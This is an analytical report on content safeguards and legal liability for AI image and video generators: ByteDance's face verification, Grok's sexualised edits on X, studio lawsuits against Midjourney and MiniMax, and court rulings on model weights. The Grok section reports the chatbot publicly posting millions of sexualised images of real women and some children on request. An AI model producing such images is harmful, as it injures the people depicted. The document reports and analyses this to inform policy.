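4. When the user later uploads another picture with the same personal identifier, ByteDance compares the face with the one it verified. If they match, no new check is necessary.

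Step 4 avoids the main statistical problem of YouTube's search because ByteDance compares each upload with one person instead of a whole register. A false match in step 4 lets someone use another person's face, whereas on YouTube it can block an innocent lookalike's video. Identical twins could probably verify themselves and then upload pictures of each other. For nearly everyone else the comparison should be hard to fool, so an impostor would do better to attack the liveness check, as Reality Defender did with Sora.

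The check also blocks some people who have permission. In a comment on ComfyUI's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation*, a visual-effects producer calls it impractical for film work. An actor may have agreed in writing to the use of their face in a film, but they still have to pass ByteDance's check. The producer expects actors to refuse because it means giving biometric data to a company they have no relationship with. The comment exaggerates one problem, since new angles of the same actor need no new check as long as the face matches, but pictures of the actor at a much younger age might fail.

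Another reader wanted to animate a picture of their grandmother and didn't know whose face the check required. ByteDance presumably compares the portrait with a live person, so only the grandmother could pass, and nobody could if she has died.

### Faces that belong to nobody

Enforcing a rule against real faces may also block invented ones. ComfyUI tells users that they can upload AI-generated portraits without verification, but adds that ByteDance's server checks each picture and returns an error for any it classifies as protected. APIYI warns more explicitly that the system may mistake a realistic AI-generated face for a real one. It tells customers to register such a face in a library first and use the resulting identifier in their requests.

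The evidence for these wrongful refusals comes from companies that sell access to the model. They deal with the customers whose pictures ByteDance rejects, so they have good reason to know that it happens, but their guides include no measurement of how often ByteDance rejects invented faces.

Some of these errors are hard to avoid because image generators are designed to produce faces that look like photographs, and as they improve, detectors have more trouble telling the two apart. ByteDance could not exempt every picture with traces of AI, because a generated portrait of Tom Hanks has such traces too. To clear an invented face properly, the company would have to establish that it does not closely resemble any living person, and there is no register of everyone's face to check against. A library of approved faces limits the inconvenience, since users have to register each invented character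 only once.

### Grok's public edits

Users of Musk's social network X can ask Grok to alter a picture by posting a request to its account. After an update at the end of December 2025, many users asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of these pictures showed children. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini.

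Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the *New York Times* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of these pictures and another to classify whether the content was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the pictures Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

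The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from a slightly longer period. Using AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65 per cent, which suggests about 3 million of the 4.6 million pictures from that period were sexualised. The group's share is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

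| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Pictures examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Who counts | Women | Men, women and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the estimate of 3 million is only about 30,000 pictures, so the definition affects that estimate far more. The estimate for children is less certain because the group scaled it up from only 101 pictures in the sample to more than 23,000. Even if the group judged every age correctly, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

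Neither figure is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures Grok made from text alone. The *Times* used models that detected only women and sexual content, so its figure doesn't separate the two either. But many of the people were certainly real. Some were well-known singers and actresses, and heise online's *Analyses* mentions a student whose altered selfie was still online days later.

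### What xAI restricted

xAI began by restricting who could use the feature. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ by a day) it limited image editing on X to paying users. The number of pictures fell considerably, but the people in the photographs were no better protected from anyone who paid.

About five days later, X restricted the edits themselves, announcing that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" any more. When Conger and colleagues published their count on 22 January, Grok was not responding to most requests for bikinis but was still putting women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website also still produced sexual pictures in private. These observations came from reporters rather than a systematic test, so they give no failure rate, but they do show that the restriction depended on the garment and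 on where the user typed the request.

Pictures already posted had to be removed separately. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised pictures of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate pictures published without consent.

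Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, and several countries, including Malaysia, blocked Grok. Some lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. A ban gave xAI a reason to act within days, which an investigation rarely does. But a government should know how often a safeguard fails before lifting a ban in return for it, and the *Times*'s findings suggest that xAI's safeguards had large gaps.

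Even an imperfect filter would have prevented most of the harm. In OpenAI's tests of Sora's filter for sexual videos of real people, 1.6 per cent were missed and 2.4 per cent were wrongly blocked. If users had made the same requests, a filter with the same error rates on Grok would have let through about 29,000 of the 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women and wrongly blocked about 62,000 of the other 2.6 million pictures. OpenAI tested videos and chose the test cases itself, so Grok's error rates would have been different, but they would have to be many times worse to change the conclusion.

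### Blocking faces or blocking edits

ByteDance mainly restricted whose pictures users could upload, while xAI eventually restricted what users could do with uploaded pictures. The table compares these rules, assuming the filters work perfectly. The middle column shows the version with a liveness check.

| Request | No real faces | Only verified faces | No sexualising edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put me on a mountain | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
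| Make my late grandmother wave | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Put me in a bikini | Blocked | Allowed, unless another rule forbids it | Blocked |
| Undress a stranger | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Show a stranger shoplifting | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Show Tom Cruise, with no upload | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Both basic rules protect unknown people without a register. A program only has to detect a face in the upload to enforce the first rule, which is much easier than identifying the person. The service needs a register when it wants to make exceptions for people who agree.

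A rule against certain edits applies regardless of who is in the photograph, so it protects celebrities, their lookalikes and private individuals alike. It also allows most harmless uses, which matters for a service whose users mainly want to edit their own holiday pictures. But someone has to define the forbidden edits, and users may find ways around the wording. If a rule mentions bikinis, they may ask for leotards, just as they may describe a plumber when a filter blocks Mario's name.

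Instead of relying on lists of garments, a service could compare the upload with the result and block any edit that makes a person look more undressed or sexualised than before. This would let a clothing shop change the background behind a swimwear model, but would block an edit that turns a graduation photograph into a swimwear picture. The filter would still make mistakes, and it would not stop an edit that makes a stranger appear to be shoplifting. Fakes of that kind are harmful because they are false, which can't be determined from either picture. A ban on real faces stops them, but it also blocks harmless uses such as the grandmother's photograph.

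Either rule also has to cover every way of reaching the model. ByteDance checks ComfyUI uploads on its own servers, so customers can't switch the check off. xAI applied its January restriction only to Grok's account on X, so users could still make the forbidden pictures in the Grok app.

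## Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against Midjourney and MiniMax

Three members of the Motion Picture Association had been suing two other AI companies for about a year when the association and ByteDance signed their agreement on Seedance in August 2026. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to an image generator, on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney on 4 September, and the court joined the two cases in November. The three studios sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose service Hailuo AI makes pictures and short videos, on 16 September 2025. No judge or jury has decided whether either company infringed copyright.

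### Darth Vader on request

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls Midjourney a "virtual vending machine". The studios list characters such as Elsa, Buzz Lightyear, Homer Simpson, Shrek and the Minions. They say a subscriber who asks for Darth Vader in a particular setting gets a high-quality picture of him there. As the law firm Sterne Kessler explains in *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, the studios also allege that a prompt can produce a protected character without naming it.

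The studios argue that Midjourney could easily prevent its service from reproducing their characters. It already blocks violence and nudity, and other services block protected characters. The studios propose rejecting prompts that ask for their characters and screening the finished pictures.

The Sony benchmark supports the studios on names, because the strictest services blocked nearly all of them. "Easily" is still an exaggeration, because descriptions often got through and detectors make many mistakes on finished pictures. Nudity is also simpler to block, because a program can recognise it without knowing who owns what. But the studios can supply a list of their characters, which makes their request more manageable than OpenAI's promise to protect everyone's characters.

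Midjourney seems to have used a filter temporarily. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing in which each side states its position, the studios say that Midjourney launched a video feature after they sued and blocked it from animating some pictures of their characters. They say Midjourney removed the block about two months later. It had never blocked still pictures. The studios cite the temporary block as proof that Midjourney could stop infringing and chose not to. Midjourney's own statement of the case doesn't mention the block.

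### Midjourney's answer

Midjourney first argues that copying pictures to train its models was fair use because the models let people make new pictures. It says it had to copy billions of publicly available pictures to teach the models how words relate to images. American courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

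Some judges have accepted the fair use defence for language models whose output doesn't resemble the training text. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) suggests that the studios' focus on outputs may weaken that defence here. Law professor Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that the limit of fair use will essentially depend on whether models reproduce substantial portions of their training data in everyday use. He also thinks developers can build image and video models entirely from licensed data, while Midjourney says there is no market for the data it would need. Resolving that disagreement wouldn't settle the dispute over outputs, since CommonCanvas was trained on licensed pictures and still drew SpongeBob.

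Midjourney's second defence is that its users decide what to make. It says the vast majority of the more than one billion pictures they have created have nothing to do with the studios. According to Midjourney, the rest include criticism, commentary, non-commercial fan art and possibly pictures made by the studios' own employees.

It also complains that the studios never sent takedown notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, online platforms can avoid liability for what users post if they remove infringing material once the owner reports it. Lawyers Bloomberg Law interviewed disagreed about whether this protection should cover a company whose own model generates the images.

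### Who makes the copy

The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, which means doing the copying itself. In case the court decides that the subscribers make the pictures, the studios also accuse Midjourney of secondary infringement, which is liability for copying by someone else and includes contributory infringement.

American courts generally require "volitional conduct" to hold someone directly liable for copyright infringement. The defendant must have done something that caused the particular copy, beyond owning a machine that other people operate. A shop with a self-service photocopier normally isn't a direct infringer when a customer copies a novel on it, because the customer brought the novel, chose the pages and pressed the button.

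A Midjourney subscriber types a few words to request an image of Darth Vader, but doesn't need to supply a picture of him. The model adds the helmet, cape and breathing apparatus. The studios also make this argument against MiniMax. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), they allege that its outputs often contain costumes, backgrounds and accessories that the prompt didn't specify.

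The argument is strongest when the prompt doesn't name the character, since someone who types "videogame, plumber" has not clearly chosen Mario. The argument is weakest when a user uploads a picture of Darth Vader and asks for a new background, because that user supplied the original, like the customer in the copy shop. Most of the disputed prompts probably fall in between, because the user chose the character but the company chose the training pictures from which the model learned what the character looks like.

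The studios also accuse Midjourney of displaying and distributing the pictures. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to do both, so Midjourney could be liable for showing a picture on its website even if a court held that the subscriber had made it.

### The Cox ruling

Until 2026 many American courts held companies liable if they knew that particular customers were infringing and continued to serve them. The dispute between music publishers and the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics shows how this rule applied to generators. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that a court at first dismissed the secondary claims because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. The court let the claims proceed after the publishers amended them to allege that Anthropic knowingly allowed such outputs and profited from them.

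On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the knowledge standard in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. According to *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement* (Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler, 2026), record companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers who shared pirated music in 2013 and 2014, and Cox cut off only 32 subscribers. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion for infringement of more than 10,000 works.

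Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if

1. it induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, or
2. it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant other use.

Cox had done neither. The Court also held that ignoring takedown notices doesn't create liability, because the DMCA only gives companies additional defences.

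Both routes come from older cases. In 1984 Universal and Disney lost to Sony because people could use its Betamax video recorder for many lawful purposes. In 2005 the file-sharing company Grokster lost because it had promoted its software for piracy.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two routes. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, an internet provider would not be liable even if a customer announced a plan to pirate. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that a power company would not be liable either. They think the ruling is mostly right for companies that only transmit data, but consider the question open for platforms that store content, receive notice of a specific infringement and do nothing.

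An image generator is even less like the power company, since it draws the picture. But the Court's test doesn't depend on how close the company is to the infringement, and a service that can draw anything clearly has non-infringing uses. Courts may still examine a single feature. After *Cox*, a contributory claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived because its toolkit for building language models allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, the case depended on those scripts, not on the toolkit as a whole. An image model would be hard to divide this way, because the same weights draw both Darth Vader and landscapes.

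### Whether it still pays to filter

The ruling weakens one legal reason to filter but leaves others in place. The table compares three ways in which Midjourney could be liable.

| Type of liability | What the studios must show | Effect of a character filter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Midjourney itself makes, displays or distributes the copies | Fewer copies, whether or not Midjourney knew of them |
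| Contributory | Users infringe, and Midjourney encouraged them or tailored the service to infringement | Helps to show that it didn't want infringement, but the law no longer requires it |
| Vicarious | Users infringe, and Midjourney can control them and profits directly from the infringement | Fewer infringements, but also proof of control |

Before *Cox*, a letter from Disney gave a company good reason to install a filter, because the company then knew about the infringement and might be liable if it changed nothing. Contributory infringement law no longer requires a company to act, even if it knows that its users generate Darth Vader every day. The lack of a filter may still count against a company that also promotes infringement. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court treated the failure to develop one as further evidence of intent, but added that this would not be enough alone.

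Vicarious liability is harder to predict. The appeals court had thrown out that part of the verdict against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Midjourney also charges subscriptions, so it could make the same argument. The studios can answer that nobody buys internet access specifically for piracy, while some people may subscribe to Midjourney for the characters. The lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian told Bloomberg Law that Midjourney doesn't want to filter recognisable characters because users like them. Midjourney already blocks nudity, which suggests that it can control what users make.

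A company can be liable for direct infringement without knowing about it or encouraging it. If a court decides that Midjourney makes the pictures, *Cox* doesn't help it, and it needs either a fair use defence or a way to stop making them. So whether American law gives companies that run generators a strong reason to filter depends largely on the volition question of who makes the pictures, which the Supreme Court didn't address.

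Even then, an imperfect filter may save less money than expected, because copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of copies. Suppose a service makes a million pictures of 100 characters, each from a different work, and a filter stops 99 per cent of them. If the remaining 10,000 pictures are spread evenly, each character appears in 100 of them, so the service still infringes all 100 works. At roughly $100,000 per work, as in the verdict against Cox, it would owe $10 million with or without the filter. The filter would probably reduce the amount per work, though, because courts set it within a range and can award more for wilful infringement.

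### MiniMax's advertisements

The studios' case under *Cox* is easier to make against MiniMax because of how the company advertised Hailuo AI. MiniMax called the service a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used generated clips of the studios' characters in ads. It also sponsored tutorials that showed users how to make videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to the law firm Offit Kurman.

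On 22 May 2026, two months after *Cox*, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. He found that the studios "plausibly allege ... widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). Loeb & Loeb summarise his reasons:

- American courts have jurisdiction over the Shanghai company because it had applied to register MINIMAX as a trademark in the United States.
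- The complaint identifies dozens of well-known characters that are distinctive enough for copyright under the Batmobile ruling. MiniMax had argued that the studios needed to show valid registrations for the characters themselves.
- The pictures that the studios' lawyers generated make it plausible that Hailuo AI readily produces infringing images on request.
- The advertising was enough to allege contributory infringement, because it was an affirmative step to induce users to infringe.

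Blumenfeld's order includes one of the allegedly infringing pictures, of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO. But the studios still have to prove their factual allegations, because at this stage a judge assumes they are true and decides only whether they would add up to a violation. The order also doesn't establish that a generator without such advertisements would be liable for what its users make. A company could avoid MiniMax's problem with contributory infringement by taking Spider-Man out of its advertisements, without changing its model.

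Midjourney has asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing in July 2026 that the studios don't allege the affirmative encouragement that *Cox* requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The complaint does accuse Midjourney of using the studios' characters to promote its service. The studios replied that *Cox* leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney responded that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on conduct by third parties.

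Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If he grants it, the direct infringement claim will continue.

### What the studios and Midjourney must disclose

Midjourney asked the studios for documents about their own use of generative AI and for every prompt their lawyers had tried while preparing the complaints. On 15 June 2026 Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin rejected most of these requests. The studios must disclose documents about generative AI intended for consumers, but not about purely internal tools. They may also keep secret the prompts they left out of the complaints, because these were part of their lawyers' preparation for the case (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*).

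The law firm Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* adds that the ruling allowed limited disclosure about technological safeguards. This disclosure could be important because the studios' own experience with AI might show whether filtering characters is as simple as they say. But Tushnet's more detailed account doesn't mention safeguards, so it is unclear how much Midjourney will learn about them.

The unused prompts would help show how often Midjourney produces a protected character. If the lawyers got Darth Vader on the first attempt, Midjourney has no effective safeguard against him. If they needed 200 attempts, the image in the complaint is as selective as the published examples from CommonCanvas. Tushnet thinks the ruling wrongly makes such questions about guardrails harder to investigate. Richlin considered the lawyers' prompts insignificant compared with the tens of millions of prompts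 from subscribers associated with the studios' works. Midjourney asked Kronstadt to overturn parts of the ruling, and at a hearing he questioned the limits on disclosure of the studios' AI development, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

Two orders from August 2026 give the studios a sample of what subscribers actually made. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) describes the procedure. For each character or group of characters, Midjourney searches its records for agreed keywords and hands over 385 of the matching jobs. A job is one prompt together with the resulting pictures or videos. The number comes from the usual formula for a margin of error $e$ at 95 per cent confidence,

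$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2,$$

where $p$ is the share of jobs that show the character and 0.5 is the worst case. To keep Midjourney from choosing convenient examples, a program converts each job's identifier into a random-looking number and takes the 385 lowest. Midjourney also provides the full list of identifiers so that the studios can check the selection.

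Each job comes with a record of Midjourney's own moderation result, which could show whether the moderation system already recognises any of the characters.

The sample works well for common results but badly for rare ones. If 70 per cent of the sampled jobs showed Darth Vader and 50 million jobs matched his keywords, the estimate would be 35 million, give or take 2.5 million. If only 8 of the 385 showed him, the true share could be from about 1 to 4 per cent, or between 500,000 and 2 million jobs. Keywords may also miss prompts that describe a character without naming it, and Midjourney can least plausibly blame the user for those.

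On 29 September Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. The copy must include captions, and someone at Midjourney must declare under penalty of perjury that it is complete. The experts can then count how many training pictures show each character and how many captions name it. A high count would support the claim about training, but it wouldn't determine who makes the picture when a subscriber asks for Shrek.

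### One picture at a time

Some of the pictures may be lawful even if Midjourney makes them. A court has to decide whether a picture is substantially similar to protected parts of the character and, if so, whether fair use covers it. Both answers vary from picture to picture, so Bloomberg Law expects the studios will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately.

In its 2023 *Warhol* decision, the Supreme Court stressed that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Someone might use a picture of Darth Vader queuing at a job centre to illustrate an article mocking Disney's redundancies, or print it on mugs to sell. Midjourney's output would be the same in both cases. The user may not have decided what to do with the picture when generating it, or may later change it so much that nobody recognises Vader.

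Under the August orders, experts may use the samples to estimate how many prompts produced a given character, but each side can still dispute whether a particular picture infringes. If one lawyer spent ten minutes on each of 10 million pictures, the review would take more than 800 years of full-time work.

The studios have two good answers. First, fair use is a defence, so Midjourney has to prove it, and a judge could deal with thousands of plain portraits of Darth Vader as a group. Second, the relevant purpose may be Midjourney's own. American courts have refused to let commercial copy shops rely on the educational purposes of their student customers. If Midjourney makes the copies, its purpose is to sell subscriptions, whether the subscriber wants a parody or a picture for a mug. On this view, the claim that many of the users' pictures are fair use depends on the claim that users decide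 what to make.

An automatic filter can't resolve any of this because its only inputs are the prompt and the picture. At best it can recognise the character, and ACEDS expects experts to count recognisable characters in the samples. Blocking every recognisable character also blocks parody and commentary, but a company that does so loses only some customers, since nobody has a legal right to make Midjourney draw Darth Vader. Releasing an infringing picture could cost the company a large sum for each work. A company that expects to be directly liable therefore has good reason to block lawful pictures along with unlawful ones. It could block fewer lawful pictures by asking users what each picture is for, but it couldn't check their answers.

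## The Ultraman, Getty Images and GEMA rulings in China, Britain and Germany

No American court has yet decided whether Midjourney or its subscribers make the disputed pictures. A Chinese court faced the same question about another service in February 2024 and held the company running it responsible. Courts in London and Munich have since considered whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on and reached opposite conclusions. Their disagreement matters to developers because filtering prompts or outputs doesn't change the weights, so it wouldn't remove a copy stored in them.

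### Ultraman in Guangzhou

Ultraman is a giant silver and red hero from Japanese television. According to LegalTech Talk's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform*, the company that licenses him in China sued the operator of an image service in December 2023. Users who typed his name or related expressions got pictures substantially similar to him. The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held the operator directly liable, in what may be the first ruling of its kind anywhere. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* reports that the licensee asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000 (about $1,400).

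The court also ordered the operator to filter. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center points out that such orders raise the question of how much filtering is enough. The Guangzhou judges specified a result rather than a method. Users who enter Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way must not get pictures substantially similar to him. Blocking only the word "Ultraman" would therefore not be enough if the name of an individual hero from the series, such as Tiga, still produced such pictures.

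"Normal" use presumably excludes people who search for wordings that the filter misses. It is less clear whether the term includes someone who describes a silver giant with glowing oval eyes without naming Ultraman. Such descriptions often worked in the Sony benchmark.

The standard also sets no acceptable error rate, so the licensee needs only one picture to argue that the filter has failed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the filter's failure rate is below 1 per cent, the operator would have to test about 300 randomly chosen normal prompts without a failure, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$.

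The licensee had also wanted Ultraman removed from the training data. The court refused because the operator had not trained the model, which came from another company. This reason would not help a company like Midjourney, which trains its own models.

The judges also found that the operator had neglected its duty of care under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* reports that they expected such services to warn users about infringement, give rights holders a way to complain, and prominently label content that might mislead the public. The judges wanted to balance this duty against the needs of a young industry. Since September 2025, national rules have required labels on AI-generated content more generally.

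### Add-on models in Hangzhou

A second Ultraman case concerned a platform where users made and shared LoRA models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to teach an existing image model something new. Instead of changing a large weight matrix $W$, the training program leaves it frozen and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. If $B$ has 768 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 768 columns, together they contain 12,288, about 2 per cent as many. A user can train such an add-on with a handful of Ultraman pictures, and other people can then combine the file with the original model to generate images of him.

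The platform displayed AI-generated pictures on its homepage under headings that included "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. The trial court ruled against the platform in September 2024, and an appeals court upheld the decision on 30 December. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the platform was liable for contributory infringement because it should have known what its users were training and didn't take effective measures to prevent or remedy it. It had to pay 30,000 yuan. According to Hogan Lovells, the trial court accepted that the platform had not created or distributed the pictures itself, but rejected its "safe harbour" defence, which protects some internet services in China from liability for their users' material.

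This rule is much stricter than the one in *Cox*, under which even actual knowledge of infringement isn't enough for liability. An American court might still hold such a platform liable if it saw the "IP Works" section as encouraging infringement.

The platform has more chances to intervene than an ordinary image service. It can check the pictures users upload for training, the add-on's name and the sample images that advertise it. But once someone has downloaded the add-on, they can use it on their own computer without any of these checks.

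In a later case, a court in Shanghai's Jinshan district held a user liable for an add-on made to draw a character called Medusa. Hogan Lovells' *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* summarises the reasoning: the user had reproduced Medusa's original expression while collecting source pictures and throughout the training, publication and use of the add-on. The ruling comes closer than the Guangzhou one to treating a model as a copy, though that is easier to do with an add-on made to draw one character than with a general model.

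### Getty Images in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Britain in 2023. Its main claim was that Stability had copied millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain and dropped this claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can avoid British copyright law by training abroad.

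Getty also dropped its claim about outputs. Stability had blocked the prompts Getty relied on, so Getty already had what it could have hoped to get from a court order. The judge therefore never decided whether the outputs infringed copyright, or whether slightly different prompts still produced them. Blocking prompts on Stability's own service doesn't affect people who download the model and run it themselves.

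The remaining claim concerned the model's weights, which people in Britain could download. British law forbids importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was such an article because making it in Britain would have involved infringement. On 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible can be an article, but held that the model was not an infringing copy. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes her reason, that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" and never has. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* summarizes her point as being that using copies to make something doesn't turn the product into a copy.

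An expert report in the case explained that diffusion models learn "the statistics of patterns" associated with concepts in their captions, according to Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?*. This describes well how a model learns Elsa from many different pictures, but it fits a memorised film poster less well. Smith's finding concerned Getty's works and the evidence about them, so it doesn't rule out that an image model could store a picture.

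Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that Smith held Stability, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for these marks because Stability controlled the training data. The Hollywood studios make a similar argument about who is responsible for generated images of Darth Vader, though trademark and copyright law have different tests.

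Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she called it a question on which reasonable lawyers may differ and said no court had considered it before for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing.

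### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after Smith's ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes the evidence in detail.

With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a particular song were. ChatGPT returned long passages word for word, sometimes mixed with invented lines. Some of the questions went to customised versions of the chatbot whose instructions described it as an expert that knew all song lyrics, so the test was slightly less neutral than it appears from the questions alone. OpenAI didn't dispute that the lyrics had been in its training data.

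OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs. Its lawyers demonstrated this with a 13-part riddle that asked, for example, for another word for "without breath" and for 6 times 6 as a number. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because GEMA's short questions had contained no such clues. They also considered the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

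The legal argument then went as follows:

1. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "in any form". German courts count any physical fixation that lets people perceive the work, directly or with technical help.
2. The lyrics are fixed in the model's weights. It makes no difference that the weights only produce probabilities, or that nobody can point to a separate record containing a song.
3. A chatbot, a screen and a simple question make the lyrics perceptible.

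The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy even though it discards part of the music. They also compared them to a type of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture. The comparison is imperfect because a standard program can decode any MP3 file, while a model may return a song's chorus and invent its verses. But the judges considered even 15 words from one song original enough to protect, so a model can infringe without storing a whole song.

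OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court held that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there serves no further analysis. If developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't let them train on protected works.

The judges also held OpenAI liable for the outputs, because it had chosen the training data and its model had determined the content of the answers. They said responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an output, but that a simple prompt is not enough.

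OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. It could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice. An adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion is not a ruling, and a decision about a chatbot's responses may not settle whether its weights are a copy.

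On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court extended its reasoning to music. It ordered the American company Suno to stop reproducing songs, including by storing them "in the form of parameters" in a model in Germany (LG München I (2026)). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The legal approaches conflict, but part of the difference is factual. Smith found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures, while the Munich judges were convinced that the models contained the works at issue.

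### From a chorus to a character

Neither Munich case concerned pictures, and it is harder to show that a model has memorised a character than a song. A language model assigns a probability to every next word or part of a word. If its average uncertainty, called perplexity, is $k$, the probability that it produces a particular sequence of $n$ such pieces is

$$P = k^{-n}.$$

One of the disputed choruses has 25 words. If each word is counted as one token for simplicity, a model with a perplexity of 20 on the chorus would reproduce it exactly with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-33}$. With a perplexity of 1.1, which would suggest memorisation, the probability would be about 9 per cent.

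There is no single correct picture of Ultraman to which such a calculation could apply. A licensee would probably have to show that

- the training data contained pictures of him,
- a simple prompt, such as his name, reliably produces him,
- the pictures have distinctive features that the prompt didn't mention,
- these features are protected expression and not just common traits of giant silver heroes.

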